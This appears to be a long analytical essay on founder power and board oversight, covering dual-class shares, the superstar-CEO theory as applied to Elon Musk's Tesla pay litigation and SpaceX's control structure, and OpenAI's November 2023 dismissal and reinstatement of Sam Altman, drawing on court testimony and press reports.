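The vision term is the value a founder can add when protected from impatient shareholders. The agency term, which is normally negative, is the loss investors expect because the founder can act selfishly and remain in charge. Suppose a comparable single-class company has a *Q* of 2. If the vision term is 0.4 and the agency term is -0.1, the dual-class company has a *Q* of 2.3. If ten years later the vision term is 0.1 and the agency term is -0.3, investors value the company less than they would with equal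 votes.

Cremers and colleagues found roughly this pattern. At the end of the year in which they listed, dual-class companies were valued 14% higher than matched single-class companies. The premium then faded, and after about seven to nine years the average dual-class company was worth less than its match. The early premium was larger where a founder still held a top management post, particularly if the founder was relatively young. Companies lost value relatively sharply when the gap widened between controlling shareholders' voting power and their equity stake. Yet only about 20% of dual-class companies moved to a single class within ten years of listing.

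These findings support a "sunset" rule, under which outside shareholders would vote after a fixed period, such as seven years, on whether to keep the founder's extra votes. But companies choose their own share structures, and investors may accept dual-class shares from the most sought-after companies. The premium would then reflect the popularity that won the founder extra votes, and would fade as that popularity faded. Consistent with this, Cremers and colleagues found that dual-class companies' sales grew no faster after listing than those of matched companies.

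The study covers only listed companies, but all four founders lost their positions while their companies were private. Share values also don't measure harm to people other than investors, such as a patient who receives a wrong blood test result.

### Reputation, votes and cash

Kalanick, who held a sixth of the votes at Uber, resigned four months after Fowler's account appeared. Holmes, who had voting control of Theranos, stayed for 32 months after the first damaging reports about the company. Both had by then lost much of the public's trust, so votes probably explain a good part of the difference in how long they lasted.

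Neumann and Bankman-Fried each had a majority of the votes, but both were gone within weeks of losing the confidence of the people whose money they needed. WeWork needed new investors, and FTX needed its customers to leave their deposits in place. Theranos, by contrast, had already raised its $700 million. Voting control seems to protect a discredited founder for about as long as the company can manage without new investment or customer deposits.

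Reputation mattered more at an earlier stage, when investors and directors decided which terms to accept and which questions to ask. WeWork's backers agreed to terms that less committed investors soon rejected, and Uber's backers gave Kalanick three board seats when they could have refused. The clearest evidence is Shultz's sworn statement that it had not occurred to him to probe Holmes's claims. FTX is the weakest evidence, because Bankman-Fried had an ordinary majority and hid the facts, and could have done both without being famous.

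Taking away founders' extra votes would therefore address only part of the problem. It would help a board that already wanted to remove its chief executive, as it might have at Theranos after 2015, but it would have done little in 2014, when the Theranos board did not yet think there was anything to investigate.

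## Elon Musk, Tesla and the legal theory of the superstar CEO

In 2018 Elon Musk held 21.9% of the votes at the carmaker Tesla, whereas Holmes, Neumann and Bankman-Fried each held a majority at their companies. Tesla's other shareholders could have outvoted him, but they and the directors rarely opposed him. Tesla is therefore a better case for studying the effect of belief in a leader separately from the effect of voting control. Hamdani and Kastiel used Tesla as a leading example in their theory of the superstar CEO, and a Delaware judge later drew on the theory in a case about Musk's pay.

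### Why loyal directors give way

Hamdani and Kastiel ask why a few chief executives can still ignore their shareholders for years, when changes in boards and shareholding have probably made most chief executives easier to control. Scholars used to blame weak boards on chief executives who helped choose their own directors and on scattered shareholders who seldom voted against them. Both problems have since eased. Independent directors made up about 75% of boards in 2005, up from 20% in 1950. Between 2000 and 2020 the proportion of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 60% to 11%, which made directors easier to replace. Shareholding also became concentrated in the large funds that Khurana described.

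Hamdani and Kastiel define a superstar CEO as one whom directors, investors and markets believe contributes uniquely to the company's value. They attribute these CEOs' power to that shared belief. Even if the belief is wrong, it leads directors to defer to the CEO and to fear that the CEO will leave or become resentful. Directors also know that the investors who elected them share the belief and probably won't thank them for confronting the CEO.

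Investors can object to a leader's conduct and still keep the leader, as they did at the software company Oracle. For six years in a row from 2012, most of the votes cast opposed the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison. He held about a quarter of the shares himself, so a large majority of the other investors' votes must have gone against it. At the same six meetings, shareholders re-elected him to the board by wide margins. The votes on pay were non-binding and put nothing at risk for investors, whereas removing Ellison might have hurt them badly.

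### How much harm a board will tolerate

Suppose a company is worth 100 with its leader and 85 without. The directors learn of misconduct that will cost the company 10, and they expect the leader to leave if they confront it. The company would be worth 90 if they ignored the misconduct and 85 if they confronted it, so they let it continue. If the misconduct would cost 20, they would act, because keeping the leader would leave the company worth only 80. The board so has reason to tolerate harm of up to 15, the value the leader is supposed to add.

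Hamdani and Kastiel's other limit is that a CEO's superstar status can fade over time. If investors come to think that another executive could do the job equally well, the CEO's supposed contribution falls to zero, and so does the harm the board will tolerate.

The example also shows why they consider adding independent directors a weak remedy. A director who is the leader's old friend might tolerate harm of 20. An independent replacement would not, but would still accept harm of 10, because on these figures doing so serves the shareholders. Adding independent directors can reduce the tolerated harm to 15 but not below it.

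Boards may pay too little attention to two assumptions behind the figure of 15. The first is that the directors have valued the leader correctly. If the company would really be worth 95 under someone else, a board that tolerates harm of 12 leaves shareholders with 88 instead of 95.

The other assumption is that a confrontation would drive the leader out. If the chance of that is only 20%, the expected loss from confronting the leader is 3, and the board should tolerate no more than that much harm. A leader who would neither leave nor work less hard has no bargaining power of this kind, so a careful board would try to find out how likely the leader is to leave.

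Researchers cannot observe what a company would be worth without its current chief executive, but they come closest when one suddenly dies or falls ill. According to studies that Hamdani and Kastiel review, share prices fall more when the executive is fairly young and new to the job. When an older, entrenched executive departs suddenly, shareholders on average make large gains. Investors evidently thought those companies would do better under someone else, yet the boards had kept the executives on. Belief in an executive's unique contribution cannot explain why the boards kept them, so the older causes of weak boards have not disappeared.

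### The SEC's conditions and the directors' insurance

In 2018, Musk settled with the SEC over his claim to have secured funding for a buyout of Tesla. He remained chief executive but had to get approval before publishing certain statements about the company, and he agreed not to deny the SEC's allegations in public. The settlement also required Tesla to appoint two more independent directors and set up a permanent committee of independent directors to oversee compliance and review managers' conflicts of interest. An amendment in April 2019 listed the topics on which Musk needed a securities lawyer's approval.

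Much of the public evidence on how these conditions worked in practice comes from *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in a shareholder's suit over Musk's pay. Robyn Denholm, who replaced Musk as chair, had declined the post until Musk asked her to reconsider. She testified that she did not know whether the new committee received reports on managers' conflicts of interest, and the committee did not review Musk's tweets. Musk testified that he decided for himself whether a tweet needed review. If he thought it did, he sent it to an in-house lawyer, waited as long as he chose, and posted it if the lawyer had not commented. He also admitted that he had told interviewers the SEC was wrong, and said he had settled only because lenders "put a gun to [his] head". Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick thought the board was either unable or unwilling to restrain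 him.

Musk paid the penalty and gave up the chair, and outsiders could easily check both. The conditions worked badly where they required Tesla's own directors and lawyers to keep saying no to him. In effect, the SEC had relied on a board that had already failed to control Musk. A monitor who reported to the SEC might have done better.

Shareholders also sued Tesla's directors for failing to oversee Musk. According to Aneiros in *Corporate Governance in the Age of Superstar CEOs*, the board decided that the premiums for directors' liability insurance were too high and did not renew the policy. Musk agreed to insure the directors personally instead. Directors' liability insurance matters most in suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, because most states restrict what the company itself may pay to settle them.

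Directors now depended on Musk to protect them against claims that they had failed to oversee him. That protection also depended on his wealth, much of which was in Tesla shares, so they had a personal reason to avoid anything that might reduce it. Aneiros adds that Tesla lost an outside check, since insurers investigate how well a board works before they set a premium. Her claim that the agreement "essentially eliminated" the board's ability to oversee Musk goes too far for an arrangement that lasted three months, because she infers the damage from the directors' incentives and doesn't identify a decision those incentives changed. Her proposal that states ban executives from insuring their own directors would still remove an obvious conflict of interest with few drawbacks.

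### The 2018 pay award

Tesla had given Musk performance-based share options in 2009 and 2012. The second award seemed to have worked well, as Tesla's market value rose from $3.2 billion to $53 billion in five years. In January 2018 the board approved a much larger award of 12 blocks of options, each over 1% of Tesla's shares. Musk would earn a block each time Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The award was worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median award at comparable companies. Shareholders approved it in March, with 73% of votes in favor, excluding those of Musk and his brother Kimbal.

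Delaware judges drop their usual deference on pay and apply a stricter test, called entire fairness, when a company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder. The defendants then usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The case therefore depended heavily on whether someone with 21.9% of the votes could control Tesla.

McCormick held that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for this transaction. His shares gave him some of that control, since opponents would have needed about 71% of the other shares to defeat him in an ordinary vote. But she put more weight on his influence over managers and directors. He was chief executive, chair and founder, and he had, in his own words, "the power to direct operational decisions". McCormick called him "the paradigmatic 'Superstar CEO'" and adopted Hamdani and Kastiel's definition of the term. She reasoned that believing the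 company depends on one person makes even independent directors too deferential and creates a "distortion field" around the board.

Many of Tesla's directors were not independent. Antonio Gracias had interests worth more than $1 billion in companies that Musk controlled and took family holidays with him. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and Musk's former divorce lawyer, carried messages between Musk and the committee. He wept with admiration for Musk during his pretrial deposition.

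McCormick gave the most weight to how little the board negotiated with Musk. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk proposed the size of the award, and the board did not seriously consider any other figure until he lowered it himself six months later. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings about the award. The committee did not compare the award with pay at other companies, which would have shown how unusual it was.

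Tesla defended the price by arguing that shareholders had offered about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. McCormick replied that Musk already owned 21.9%. Before allowing for any new shares, that stake alone would gain about $131 billion if Tesla's value grew by $600 billion, more than twice the maximum value of the award. Musk had also said throughout that he did not intend to leave, and the award did not require him to spend a set amount of time at Tesla. The directors had never asked whether they needed the award to keep him. In the terms of the earlier example, they made a large concession to prevent a departure without estimating how likely it was.

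McCormick cancelled the award in January 2024.

### What the ruling says about the theory

The opinion supports Hamdani and Kastiel less than its language suggests. Their distinctive claim is that even directors with no ties to a superstar CEO will defer to one. Gracias, Ehrenpreis, Kimbal Musk and James Murdoch all had strong personal or business links to Musk, so their deference can be explained without that claim. McCormick also combined several sources of influence and remarked that one alone would rarely be enough.

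Denholm and Brad Buss, another member of the compensation committee, are better evidence. Their main potential conflict was their pay as directors, which Denholm called "life-changing", but the plaintiff did not argue that Musk had set it to make them loyal. Both went along with the process. Linda Johnson Rice had no compromising ties, but she played no part in the committee's negotiations. This is a very small sample, and large directors' fees, rather than belief in Musk, could explain some of the deference.

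Outsiders were cautious too. ISS, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, recommended rejecting the award and called its size "staggering". But ISS wrote in an internal email that it had avoided one argument because it would have amounted to calling the board too weak to stand up to Musk. When two large investors decided to vote no, Musk asked Maron to tell one of them that he was "very offended". He also wanted a call with one of them to persuade it to sell its Tesla shares and never invest in his companies again. An investor who believed in Musk's future companies could lose the chance to invest in them by opposing him.

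Hamdani and Kastiel had also doubted whether courts should use superstar status in this way. They argued that their theory explains why a judge might treat a superstar as a controlling shareholder but "does not necessarily justify" doing so. A superstar can take only as much value from a company as investors think that person contributes, while someone with a majority of votes faces no such limit. No clear line separates a superstar from a merely good chief executive, and a judge deciding whether a superstar's pay is fair may have to put a price on the superstar's talent. A test based on votes would be more predictable but would overlook other sources of influence.

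### The appeal, Texas and Delaware's new statute

The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty but agreed that cancelling the whole award was the wrong remedy. Cancellation is appropriate when a court can put both sides back where they started. Here it would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and neither that work nor the shareholders' gains from it could be returned.

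The plaintiff, Richard Tornetta, had asked for no other remedy by that stage, so he received $1 in damages. The court also replaced his lawyers' $345 million fee with a much smaller one based on the work they had done. Musk's pay package had been worth $59 billion when it vested and had since more than doubled in value, according to *Delaware High Court Hands Tesla and Musk Win in Pay Package Fight* (2026) by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented the directors.

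Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* points out that the justices could have rejected McCormick's broad definition of control. They chose the narrower ground instead, so they did not rule on her findings about Musk's influence over the board.

By then Musk had moved Tesla out of the court's jurisdiction for future disputes of this kind. Within an hour of McCormick's ruling, he announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its legal home to Texas, according to LexPlug's *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk*. Tesla moved in 2024, and *Elon Musk's $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that other companies followed. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* says that the rulings contributed to a perception among founders and investors that Delaware's courts might be hostile to them.

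In 2025 Delaware's legislature changed the law on the two points that had mattered most in Musk's case. His 21.9% of the votes would have fallen short of the new one-third minimum for leaders like him, and the legislature strengthened the presumption that listed companies' directors are independent. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) concluded that the statute would effectively overturn McCormick's findings on these issues if it survived a constitutional challenge then before the Supreme Court.

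The statute can reasonably be defended on grounds close to Hamdani and Kastiel's point about predictability. But the sequence of events also resembles what their theory describes inside a company. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from the companies incorporated there, so its lawmakers had reason to fear departures, much as a board fears losing a star CEO. This does not prove that fear motivated them, since many corporate lawyers had criticised the earlier case law on its merits.

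### The shareholders' bargain

Musk's defenders say that Tesla's shareholders understood the deal they were making. They offered him nothing unless the company grew enormously, and its market value rose from about $50 billion when the board approved the award to more than $1 trillion at the end of 2021. After McCormick cancelled the award, Tesla asked shareholders to approve it again, and 72% did so in June 2024. The Washington Legal Foundation, which backed the appeal, argues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025) that judges should not take away what shareholders chose to give.

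The first vote gives that argument weak support, because Tesla had wrongly described key directors as independent and left out its own forecasts. A plan the board reviewed in December 2017 implied that Tesla would meet three of the revenue and profit targets in 2018 alone. The company did not disclose until May 2018, after the vote, that it considered three targets more than 70% likely to be met. In Tesla's favour, its internal forecasts were often too optimistic, and Musk still needed the company's market value to rise by $50 billion for each block of options.

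Shareholders in 2024 were much better informed, since they could read McCormick's account of the negotiations. She refused to give the new vote any effect, partly because Tesla had raised it as a defence only after the trial and partly because she found the new proxy statement misleading too. Still, it is hard to believe that most of these shareholders misunderstood the main facts about Musk and the board.

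But even a fully informed vote cannot settle whether the price was fair. In the earlier example, rational shareholders who expected the leader to leave would approve any payment below 15, so their approval shows only that they preferred paying to losing the leader. Whether 14 is too much depends on who deserves the value that a unique leader adds, and Hamdani and Kastiel take no side on that question. Tesla's growth doesn't settle it either because, as McCormick observed, the defendants made no effort to prove that the award had caused the growth, and Musk's existing shares already gave him a powerful reason to pursue it.

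The threat that Musk would leave was more serious by 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that he had asked for at least 25% of Tesla's votes and threatened to build his AI and robotics products elsewhere if he did not get them. He said in 2024 that he did not want so many votes that he would keep control "even if I go bonkers". In 2025 the board proposed an award worth up to $1 trillion, which could raise his stake from about 11% to 25% or more over ten years if Tesla met very ambitious targets. Denholm argued that Tesla risked losing Musk without it. Shareholders approved the award in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast.

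The board had a better case than in 2018, because this time Musk had threatened to take Tesla's most promising projects elsewhere and had his own AI company, xAI, which he had founded in 2023. But the directors had helped to weaken their own position by letting him run other companies without agreeing how much time he owed Tesla. They responded to his threat with a larger award, whereas most chief executives who made a similar threat would risk dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit.

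Tesla's history also suggests that a superstar CEO's power is only loosely limited over time. As McCormick noted, the company's market value fell to about $380 billion after the November 2022 trial. That was more than 60% below its level at the end of 2021. Musk had by then bought Twitter and was spending most of his time there, and some investors had begun to see him as a liability. Directors did not remove him, and by 2024 most shareholders were again willing to pay him. Hamdani and Kastiel could reply that investors had never fully lost faith in him. That may be true, but without a separate measure of investors' faith, their theory would fit the facts whether directors kept him or removed him.

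The pay awards may matter less for oversight than the decisions that shareholders never voted on. After buying Twitter, Musk asked roughly 50 Tesla engineers to "volunteer" to help him assess Twitter's engineering team, and no director objected. Murdoch testified that the audit committee was monitoring the arrangement, but he could not estimate how many engineers were involved.

### SpaceX and xAI

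Musk later secured the voting control at SpaceX that he lacked at Tesla. In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, which had already merged with X (formerly Twitter). SpaceX went public in June, raising a record $75 billion. Musk kept 82.4% of the votes through shares with ten votes each, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). He was due to hold about 42.5% of the equity, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO Is Designed to Keep Musk in Absolute Control*. He therefore bears a large part of any loss, unlike a founder who keeps control with a 10% stake.

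SpaceX's rules protect Musk from removal more than an ordinary founder's extra votes would. Only holders of the ten-vote shares, voting as a separate class, can remove him as chief executive or chair, and he owned 93.6% of that class before the listing. He could sell enough shares to lose his overall majority and still keep both posts, as long as he held most of the ten-vote class. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk, who called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack that power, which Tesla's directors had but were reluctant to use.

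Investors also gave up much of their ability to sue. SpaceX requires them to take securities claims to arbitration and bars class actions, in which many people with small losses share the cost of one case. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the scheme as a private version of federal securities litigation without class actions. An investor who lost $5,000 would have to bring a separate claim, which could easily cost more than the loss. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the provisions may discourage claims against directors and officers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

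Shareholders also need to own 3% of SpaceX to sue on its behalf, the kind of suit Tornetta brought over Musk's pay at Tesla. Delaware sets no such minimum. Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO governance structure raises shareholder accountability risks* valued a 3% stake at $52.5 billion before the listing. At the $2.1 trillion valuation of the first day's trading, it would have been worth $63 billion.

Some large investors objected in advance. In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the Californian pension fund CalPERS wrote to criticise six features of the plan, according to The Texas Lawbook. These included the permanent extra votes, the limits on removing Musk, and his holding three senior posts at SpaceX while running other companies. Demand for the shares was still strong. SpaceX sold them at $135 each, and they closed 19% higher on the first day.

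SpaceX's investors accepted terms broadly similar to those WeWork's prospective investors had refused in 2019, so disclosure does not always lead buyers to reject a powerful founder. Confidence in Musk is one likely reason for the difference, though SpaceX also had a far stronger business, with a leading satellite internet network and large government contracts. Its current results still made it a risky investment. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports a loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, and a loss almost as large in the first three months of 2026.

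Hamdani and Kastiel left leaders with majority control out of their theory because such leaders can stay in power even if nobody believes in them. But Musk's control of SpaceX fits their account of founders who bargain for extra votes while investors still believe in them. If the leader in the earlier example had such votes, shareholders' only option when the harm passed 15 would be to sell their shares at a price that already reflected the damage.

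This arrangement also covers xAI's models. If Musk wanted to release one that xAI's safety staff considered dangerous, SpaceX's directors could object, but he has enough votes to replace them and they cannot dismiss him. Any effective refusal would have to come from outside the company, such as from a regulator, a court or a large customer.

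## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. Unlike SpaceX's directors, who cannot dismiss Elon Musk, they had full power to dismiss him, and he held no special votes that would have let him replace them. Because voting control cannot explain the board's defeat, OpenAI is a better case than WeWork or Theranos for judging how much trust, money and a board's own mistakes can matter.

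### A board with no duty to investors

Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a form of AI more capable than people, would benefit all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company beneath the nonprofit to raise money, but capped what investors could earn. Microsoft could receive at most 100 times its initial investment, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

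The nonprofit's directors controlled the company. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter about OpenAI's structure, points out that the directors had a legal duty to put the public's interests before investors' interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A majority of directors could remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the week of the crisis, described the board as answerable only to itself.

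In June 2023, Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that people should not trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him.

### What Altman left out, according to the directors

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. Several former directors and executives testified under oath.

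Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director from Georgetown University, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Toner concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She cited the launch as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

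Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner has no such tie. The omission may have looked less serious then than it does now, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and few people there expected it to become so popular.

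In a May 2024 podcast, Toner made more serious complaints. She said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots to support their accounts.

Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The directors did not accuse him of a single decisive offence. Such a pattern is a sensible reason for a part-time board to act because the directors, like the board in Aghion and Tirole's model, depended on their leader's information. They believed they could no longer rely on it, so they had lost their main way of judging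 anything else Altman proposed.

### A memo that nobody checked

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was also a director. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman's biographer, had reported that he waited, and Sutskever confirmed it under oath.

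Changes in the board's membership explain why Sutskever waited. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so removing Altman took five votes. Zilis and two other directors then left, which reduced the board to six and the necessary majority to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors had exactly four votes. The independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats.

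The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also relied on Murati for events he had not witnessed. He accused Altman of lying to her about whether a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought that the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by OpenAI's safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. At his deposition, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He also wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar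 behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, whom Sutskever did not ask either.

When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." George Shultz had said the same about not probing Elizabeth Holmes's claims at Theranos. Although Sutskever believed accusations against a leader rather than a leader's own claims, both men failed to check what they were told, which left their boards short of facts. Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience for the hurried process.

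Second-hand accusations may still be true. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati stood by her criticisms, which she called "completely management related", in a deposition played at the trial. In September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, she had complained of constant panic and changing priorities in a document she wrote for Altman. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director who had voted to remove Altman also testified against him.

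The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Altman with a list of four former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed with them. Molo also challenged him for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect interest. When asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so", according to DW.

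### From 17 to 21 November

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. They told Altman he was fired in a video call around noon California time the next day, minutes before telling the public. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and expected "a seamless transition".

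The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Three senior researchers left the same day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Microsoft had received little notice, and its share price fell.

On Saturday the directors began discussing Altman's return. According to press reports, they agreed in principle to resign but missed the deadline. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital wanted him back. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

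That weekend the directors also talked to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire Altman, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. In a new statement, they said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign it.

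Field describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2.30 a.m. Murati wrote, "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors had taken her through all their reasons and were convinced he had to go. Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors a letter from the staff. She thought it would make no difference, because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

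Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and Nadella offered jobs to every OpenAI employee. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) signed a letter threatening to quit and join them unless the directors resigned, though Field puts the number of signatures above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed and apologised in public.

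OpenAI's staff were also waiting to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk.

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct. According to a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, he had earlier insisted that everyone who voted to remove him should go. The directors therefore won some concessions, since one of the four stayed and Altman had less formal power than before.

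### The WilmerHale review

Altman was off OpenAI's board for less than four months. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings but no full report. The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman his seat back.

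WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. An outsider cannot learn from either finding whether Altman misled the directors. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's November statement had accurately described its reasons. This supports the view that the directors were sincere, but they could still have been wrong about Altman's conduct.

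The firm was more definite about how the old board had acted. It found that the directors had rushed, had not warned important stakeholders, had not investigated fully and had not let Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's testimony supports much of this.

WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Toner complained of false information about safety processes, and Sutskever's memo included the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. The accounts are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman said about safety reviews but did not think any particular product was dangerous. This distinction matters little for a board with OpenAI's mission, though, because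 directors who cannot trust what they are told about safety reviews cannot judge whether a product is safe.

Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, also owed their board seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and they may have judged the evidence fairly. But a finding that Altman had deceived the board would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. A published report would have let others check their judgement, and The New Yorker reported that many employees and executives had expected one. Salomon Brothers, by contrast, had let investigators see its lawyers' advice.

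After Altman returned, OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, created new board committees and added three outside directors. These measures might have helped the old board, which had relied on a few executives for its evidence. But the new directors also knew that most of the directors who had used the board's greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, had lost their seats.

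### How Musk's lawsuit ended

The trial produced far more public evidence than the review, but it produced no ruling on whether Altman had been honest. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's for-profit structure. Michigan Public reported that he also sought up to $150 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit. He accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach of charitable trust.

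After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed.

The jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. His lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase on separate antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

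The testimony therefore has to be judged on its own merits. Witnesses gave it under oath and lawyers for both sides could question them, which makes it better evidence than a podcast. But Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, Sutskever had founded another AI company, and Altman had his job to defend. The directors' complaint that Altman kept them poorly informed is fairly well supported, because several people made it independently about events they had experienced themselves. Some of the accusations in Sutskever's memo remain hearsay.

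### Trust in Altman

The board may have reinstated Altman because people trusted him, because staff wanted to protect their shares, because Microsoft forced it to, or because the directors lost support by not explaining why they had dismissed him. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

If trust in Altman was decisive, we would expect some people to have followed him before they knew where they would work next, and those who knew him best to have stayed loyal. Brockman and the three researchers fit the first prediction because they resigned on Friday, more than two days before Microsoft's offer, and put their own shares at risk. They may also have expected Altman to start another company soon, but that too would have required trust in him.

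Murati and Sutskever do not fit the second prediction. They knew the accusations against Altman because they had supplied many of them, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and others may have signed for the same reason. In the letter, staff criticised the way the directors had dismissed Altman and said it had jeopardised their work.

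Some employees may also have signed under pressure. Toner said many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once almost everyone had signed, a missing name would have stood out. The 97% figure is therefore strong evidence that the staff were united against the board, but it does little to show that they trusted Altman.

### The staff's shares

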